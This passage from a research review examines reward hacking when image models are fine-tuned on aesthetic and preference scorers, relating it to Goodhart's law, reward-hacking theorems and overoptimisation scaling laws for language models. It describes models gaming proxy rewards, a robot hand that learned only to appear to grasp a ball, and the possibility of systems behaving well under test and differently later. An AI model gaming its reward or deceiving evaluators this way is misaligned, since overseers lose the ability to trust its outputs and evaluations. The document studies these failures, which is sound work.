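where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each rescaled to length one. In the first stage, they freeze the image model and spend 3,000 steps adjusting b so that the model's own pictures score as highly as possible. In the second stage, they freeze b and train the image model on the corrected score for 20 steps.

Apart from the rescaling, D²-Align's new embedding is e + 2b. For a picture with embedding z, the correction adds about 2b·z to the score. Like the LAION score, this bonus doesn't depend on the prompt and is linear in the embedding. The first stage finds whatever direction raises the scores of the untuned model's pictures, without any human judgement of what looks glossy. The method may therefore work partly by pulling the model back towards its original output, as a KL penalty would, rather than by removing a bias that people dislike.

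The comparison also doesn't hold the reward equal. With CLIP in the reward, D²-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score only from 0.310 to 0.314, so it had little chance to over-optimise that score. SRPO didn't raise it in either run. But limited training can't fully explain the results, since D²-Align's pictures covered more styles than the untrained model's. In a separate test on 100 prompts, people also chose D²-Align's picture as the best of five 48.2% of the time.

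### Oversaturated scenes and extra limbs

Janus-Pro, the model in Hong and colleagues' study, builds a picture one image token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model writes text. Unlike diffusion and flow models, it doesn't use denoising, so if its pictures also deteriorate, denoising can't be the only cause.

Hong and colleagues compared three rewards. HPSv2 was their example of a reward based on looks and human preference. The other two measured consistency with the prompt. GDino uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, and ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

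The two kinds of reward failed differently. Training with HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while measures of composition and prompt consistency fell. With the smaller model, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with GDino and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism, and scores for aesthetics and human preference fell.

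Models trained on all the rewards also produced bad anatomy and geometry, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not correct this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one that contained such artefacts. HPSv2 gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to guessing. The LAION predictor did so in only 84, and more often gave the defective picture the higher score. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a detector can recognise a racket even when it is bent.

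Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a vision-language model to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They used about 200 labelled pictures and an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote the prompt to reduce the model's mistakes, without retraining the model. The final prompt includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

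The table gives WISE scores for the larger Janus-Pro. The second number in each pair is for training with ArtifactReward added.

| Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| GDino | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPSv2 + GDino | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

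Hong and colleagues conclude that combining rewards only partly solves the problem, since the pictures from HPSv2 + GDino were still oversaturated and contained artefacts. The combination did rather well on the WISE scores, though. Without ArtifactReward, it was the only one of the four rewards in the table that clearly improved consistency, and it also raised the other two scores. Adding ArtifactReward mainly improved realism and usually lowered aesthetics somewhat. WISE does not measure how much pictures for the same prompt differ, so these results don't show whether ArtifactReward preserves variety.

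### People nobody asked for

Nearly all the scorers so far use CLIP or a similar encoder, so their failures might come from the encoder. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built DiNa-LRM, a scorer that instead uses the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It takes the prompt and the compressed image as input, without decoding the image into pixels. They trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons between pictures.

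They then used DiNa-LRM to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO, while checking the results with PickScore. Both scores rose at first, but PickScore later stalled or even declined. By step 780, the model was sometimes adding people to scenes that did not call for any, apparently because DiNa-LRM gives higher scores to pictures with people in them. It had also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt did not ask for a realistic picture or a photograph.

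The drift in style resembles the early move from photographs to artistic drawings in Black and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't contradict the prompt either, but extra people can. If a prompt asks for an empty street and the picture adds a woman, the picture may still contain every object that the prompt named, so a detector that looks only for requested objects would not penalise the addition. Liu and colleagues warn in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that training on PickScore may produce more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, even when the prompts don't explicitly ask for them.

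The DiNa-LRM paper also acknowledges that its model tends to prefer an attractive picture that departs slightly from the prompt to a less attractive one that follows it exactly. It says most scorers built on vision models probably share this tendency. In the paper's experiments, KL penalties and limits on update size delayed reward hacking, and the paper recommends adding a score that specialises in prompt alignment.

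### What developers add to the reward

Developers have moved in the same direction, for example with the separate prompt-following score in the Qwen-Image-2.0-RL pipeline. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and combines four kinds of reward:

- A preference score covers general visual quality. It comes from PickScore and a new model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of AI models.
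- A faithfulness score rewards the content that the prompt requests.
- A constraint score penalises unwanted additions.
- A further penalty targets the kinds of reward hacking that the developers have already observed.

Both preference models take the prompt as input, and the people who voted knew what the pictures were supposed to show. But the paper says the preference reward "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence", so the reward also needs the faithfulness score. The constraint score addresses additions like DiNa-LRM's unrequested people. The developers also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of pictures while training the Arena model. This should make it harder for an image model to raise its score just by making colours stronger, as happened with HPSv2.

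Such recipes may not reflect how most deployed models are trained. In 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models mostly relied on ReFL and DPO (direct preference optimisation). DPO trains the image model on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures, without a separate reward model. The image model still learns from people's overall preferences, so it could also produce better-looking pictures that miss small details of the prompt.

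### How much of the prompt survives

When the reward takes the prompt as input, the model earns a higher reward by keeping its images of wolves distinct from its images of snakes. In the experiments on FLUX.1-dev, a prompt for a portrait still produced a portrait, and the images did not turn into the textures that Kang and colleagues saw.

Smaller details of the prompt are less secure. HPSv2.1 reduces the whole prompt to a single embedding. Drawing a snake instead of a wolf should lower the image's match with the prompt a great deal, but drawing four sandwiches instead of three, or using colour in a picture meant to be black and white, probably lowers it much less. A glossier finish can then offset the loss. Stricter rewards can protect such details, as the rise in GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% shows, but only the ones they check.

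A reward that scores each picture separately, even a strict one, gives the model no reason to vary its drawings of a wolf. PickScore takes the prompt as input, but a model trained on it still produced nearly the same picture from different seeds until the researchers added a KL penalty. Preserving variety requires such a penalty or a reward for diversity, like the one in GARDO, which He and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev.

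## What does the case show about optimising proxy rewards in general?

General accounts of proxy rewards usually start from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this history and notes that attempts to state the law mathematically are recent. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The falls in ImageReward suggest that semantic collapse is an example of the strong form.

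### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, because choosing the highest-scoring options also selects for errors that raise the score. If the error in an aesthetic score varies as much as real beauty does, and both follow a bell curve, a picture that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point more beautiful than average. Higher-scoring pictures are still more beautiful on average, so this mechanism can explain why high scores overstate beauty, but not why pictures get worse as the score rises.

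Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of fitting a simple curve to data from a narrow range, where the terms it leaves out are too small to notice. The LAION predictor fits this example closely, since it is a linear function and training pushes the images it scores far beyond those its raters saw. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a second version, in which the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure. If CLIP's encoder misreads dissolving animals, the second version would be the closer match.

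With causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection to the goal. Among existing pictures, a high aesthetic score probably goes with a clear subject, because a painter skilled enough to handle light well can usually also paint a recognisable wolf. Fine-tuning can raise the score without that skill. LAION used the predictor to filter existing pictures, which left the connection intact. Keeping the best of 16 generated pictures is similarly safe, but that does not prove that causal Goodhart is the cause of the collapse, because selecting this way also keeps scores within the ordinary range.

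Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In the standard example, the authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. An image model has no goals, so the collapse has no equivalent of the breeders and is not a case of adversarial Goodhart.

The aesthetic score also doesn't take the prompt into account. This flaw is harder to classify, but it is closest to extremal Goodhart. Before fine-tuning, the model usually draws what the prompt describes, whether or not the picture is attractive, so the flaw does little harm. It starts to matter when training moves the model away from that behaviour.

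Diversity collapse is an example of a proxy reward diverging from the goal only if the goal concerns a whole set of pictures, because maximising even a perfect score for single pictures would lead to the same collapse.

### Qualities that the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but rewards a machine for only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once.

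The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. A state with a missing attribute above its minimum can't be final, because the machine could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and get a higher reward.

This need not be bad for the person, since the gains might outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the losses eventually outweigh the gains. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns usually make the first condition hold.

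Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Total utility eventually falls below its starting value whichever two attributes the designer rewards.

A smaller version of the case, with only two attributes, looks (a) and content (b), shows the pattern. Suppose the user's utility is a + b, a² + b² cannot exceed 100, and the model is rewarded only for looks.

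| Looks | Content | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The user gains at first, because a little content buys a lot of beauty, and loses later as the exchange gets worse.

The LAION score has a constraint of the same form, because CLIP embeddings have a fixed length. Near the maximum score, looks and content must therefore trade off against each other, at least as CLIP represents them.

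Further down they need not compete, since DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score with far less damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a change efficient if no other change would have earned the machine at least as much reward without disturbing any attribute more. By the scores Lee and colleagues report, DRaFT's result was not efficient, because DAS stayed closer to the original model in both ImageReward and diversity. The theorem about competing attributes therefore explains why collapse must eventually happen, but not why it happened so early.

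The paper also analyses two remedies. The first is to forbid any change in the attributes that the reward omits, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. A KL penalty is a crude substitute because it discourages all changes, including the improvements developers want. The second remedy is to revise the reward repeatedly. If the machine is efficient, rewarding the attributes that currently matter most guarantees improvement for a while, and then the person must choose which attributes to reward again. Developers do this informally when they add a penalty for each kind of reward hacking they notice.

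### Almost every proxy is hackable

It would be useful to know in advance which proxies are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict standard. Two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A policy is a rule for acting, such as an image model's way of turning prompts into pictures. A proxy reward is unhackable if no change to the policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward.

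Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies, meaning those that can never rise while the true reward falls, hardly exist. If the available policies include all small variations on at least one policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant across them. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum, so each reward has one direction of change along which it rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, some small change raises one reward while lowering the other. Considering only policies that already score well does not avoid the problem.

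When the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a person values the three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because any increase in it leaves at least as many rooms clean. If the reward covers only the attic, it can be hacked, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

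The theorem does not strictly cover image models, since a network with a fixed number of weights cannot produce every possible distribution of pictures. But the theorem is not needed for the LAION score, because in experiments fine-tuned models have scored higher than the original model while drawing worse pictures of the requested animals.

But calling a reward hackable reveals little about how dangerous it is. HPSv2 and GenEval are almost certainly hackable too, although they cause different damage. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as when an excellent policy has a low proxy reward but training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

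*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a looser definition. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The aesthetic score would presumably count as hackable, because the policy that maximises it draws the same picture for every prompt. But the definition might not apply to the score at all, since Ba and colleagues found that its ratings predicted users' choices between pictures barely better than guessing.

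### How far can optimisation go?

Developers need to know how much they can optimise against a proxy before the results get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Consulting people at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

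The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives:

| KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
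|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

For choosing the best of n answers, the formula was R = d(α − βd), with different coefficients. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it can predict results beyond the data used to choose it. Best-of-n moves a model only a short way. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for Clark and colleagues' best of 16 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

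Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their results took longer to deteriorate. Gao and colleagues interpret α mainly in terms of regressional Goodhart and β in terms of extremal Goodhart. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out the role of data more precisely. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

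√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further from the original model stops helping once K exceeds about ln M. Their tests used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. While data is the limit, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would increase the gain by only about 9%.

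No one appears to have fitted such a curve to an image model. Jena and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, and Kang and colleagues plotted alignment and diversity against the aesthetic score, but neither group fitted a law to the results. One obstacle is that the KL divergence, which goes on the horizontal axis, is harder to measure for diffusion models. A language model gives an exact probability for each word it writes, and all the words are part of the answer, so researchers can estimate the divergence directly. For a diffusion model, they usually have only an upper bound.

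The curve might also have a different shape from the one Gao and colleagues' formula gives. In the earlier worked example, if photos and paintings are truly worth their scores of 5 and 6 and textures are worth nothing, the true average peaks at d ≈ 0.63 as the KL penalty weakens. It returns to its starting value by d ≈ 1.08, only 1.7 times as far, and at d = 2.5 it has dropped from 5.1 to 1.6. This fall is steeper than in the formula because one bad kind of picture takes over suddenly. Real pictures degrade more gradually, and an experiment would have to show which shape is closer to the real curve.

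Researchers could run an experiment in which a large scorer that receives the prompt serves as the gold standard. They would train small scorers on its choices and fine-tune an image model to maximise each small scorer's score. To imitate the aesthetic case, one small scorer would never receive the prompt. More data should reduce the other small scorers' errors, but this one could never learn to reward images for showing the animal named in the prompt.

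### Rare, enormous errors

Most results about KL penalties assume that extreme errors in the reward are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows.

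In that case, a model can earn a very high reward while barely changing. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. In the original model, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A model that produced them 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Errors above 100,000, produced once in 10,000 outputs, would raise it by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0024. Making the errors still larger and rarer can shrink the penalty as far as one likes, while the true utility ends up no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

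They proved the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of utility. In that case, if utility has no upper limit, it grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They tested two open reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of words with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

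The aesthetic collapse cannot be an instance of catastrophic Goodhart, because the LAION score has a maximum and, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a bounded reward rules it out. With a bounded score, a model that stays close enough to the reference model can't change its average score very much.

The image case clearly violates the remaining condition, independence. The score seems to overrate textures that have lost their subject more than any other pictures, so large errors go with low utility. Kwa and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because those reward models also seemed unlikely to have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that long-tailed discrepancies favour Goodhart's law, but the aesthetic score shows that optimisation can do serious harm without them.

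### Do language models fail in the same way?

The rise and fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues found also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, such as DPO, which is also used for many image models. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

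In language models, the counterpart to oversaturated colours is excessive length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring them higher after the extra length has stopped being useful. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The 2024 study of direct methods found that correcting for length did not relieve over-optimisation and may even have made it worse. Combining rewards had a similar limitation for Hong and colleagues' image models.

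Optimising a reward can also reduce variety. In a 2025 experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a small language model was rewarded equally for two answers but nearly always ended up giving just one. The experiment isolates the effect well because the reward had no error to exploit. However, it is much simpler than real language-model training and does not show how much variety a large model loses when it writes essays or solves problems.

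Starting with a larger or stronger model seems to have a broadly similar effect in language and image generation, and it did not remove the problem in either. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Among the image models trained on HPSv2 or HPSv2.1, the stronger ones also had less to gain, and they lost some prompt alignment.

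KL penalties may work differently in the two cases. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. In *Flow-GRPO*, the penalty visibly preserved variety while barely lowering PickScore. The two results are compatible because the gold score rated answers one at a time and would not have reflected a loss of variety.

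Extreme semantic collapse has no close parallel in these language experiments, because their reward models receive both the question and the answer. The equivalent would be a language model rewarded for elegant prose by a judge who never reads the question. Such a model would probably learn to write the same elegant paragraph whatever the question.

### Misalignment in miniature, or a badly chosen reward?

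An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers want. Researchers who worry about misalignment in powerful systems have reasons to take the image case seriously. Nobody set out to make models that ignore prompts. The proxy looked sensible and optimising it helped at first, but when the pictures began to deteriorate, the score didn't reflect it. Researchers can reproduce all of this in an hour and a half of training, using a published scorer and a model that anyone can download, so they can change one cause at a time.

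Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation that their setup captures only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. The image case has both, because the predictor's beauty scores can be wrong and its raters were never asked about the prompt.

The opposing argument is that this is an ordinary mistake in specifying a task, since developers rewarded only beauty and predictably lost something else. *PRDP* (2024) demonstrated this with the LAION predictor. Without a KL penalty, DDPO ignored the prompts completely and generated similar images for all of them, whereas PRDP, the paper's own method with a penalty, kept the right content. The paper describes reward hacking as exploiting inaccuracies in the reward model, but a score that was never meant to measure prompt alignment isn't inaccurate when it ignores the prompt.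 Anyone who reads the predictor's code can see that the prompt is missing, whereas the difficult cases of misalignment involve omissions that nobody has thought of.

The damage is also unusually easy to detect, because anyone can see that a smear is not a wolf. Other systems can learn to satisfy the people who check them without doing the task. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Some damage to images is also harder to notice. A loss of diversity can be missed because each picture may look fine by itself, and a wrong number of sandwiches can be missed because a viewer may not count them.

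An image model has no goals and does not know that a scorer exists, so it cannot behave well during a test in order to behave differently later. Gao and colleagues did not expect this behaviour from their language models either, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for systems capable of it. Evidence from image models therefore cannot show how likely deliberate deception is, or whether the same remedies would work against it.

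Much of the disagreement depends on whether the problems persist once the reward takes the prompt into account. FLUX.1-dev still lost prompt alignment and showed preference mode collapse when its reward was HPSv2.1, which takes the prompt as input, so leaving out the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. These failures are milder, but checking the reward's inputs would not have revealed their cause. One can still call them misspecification, because HPSv2.1 weights looks and details differently from the user. By that standard, though, nearly every proxy is misspecified, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that developers should expect this. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a model in a controlled setting, then checking the model itself before anyone relies on it.
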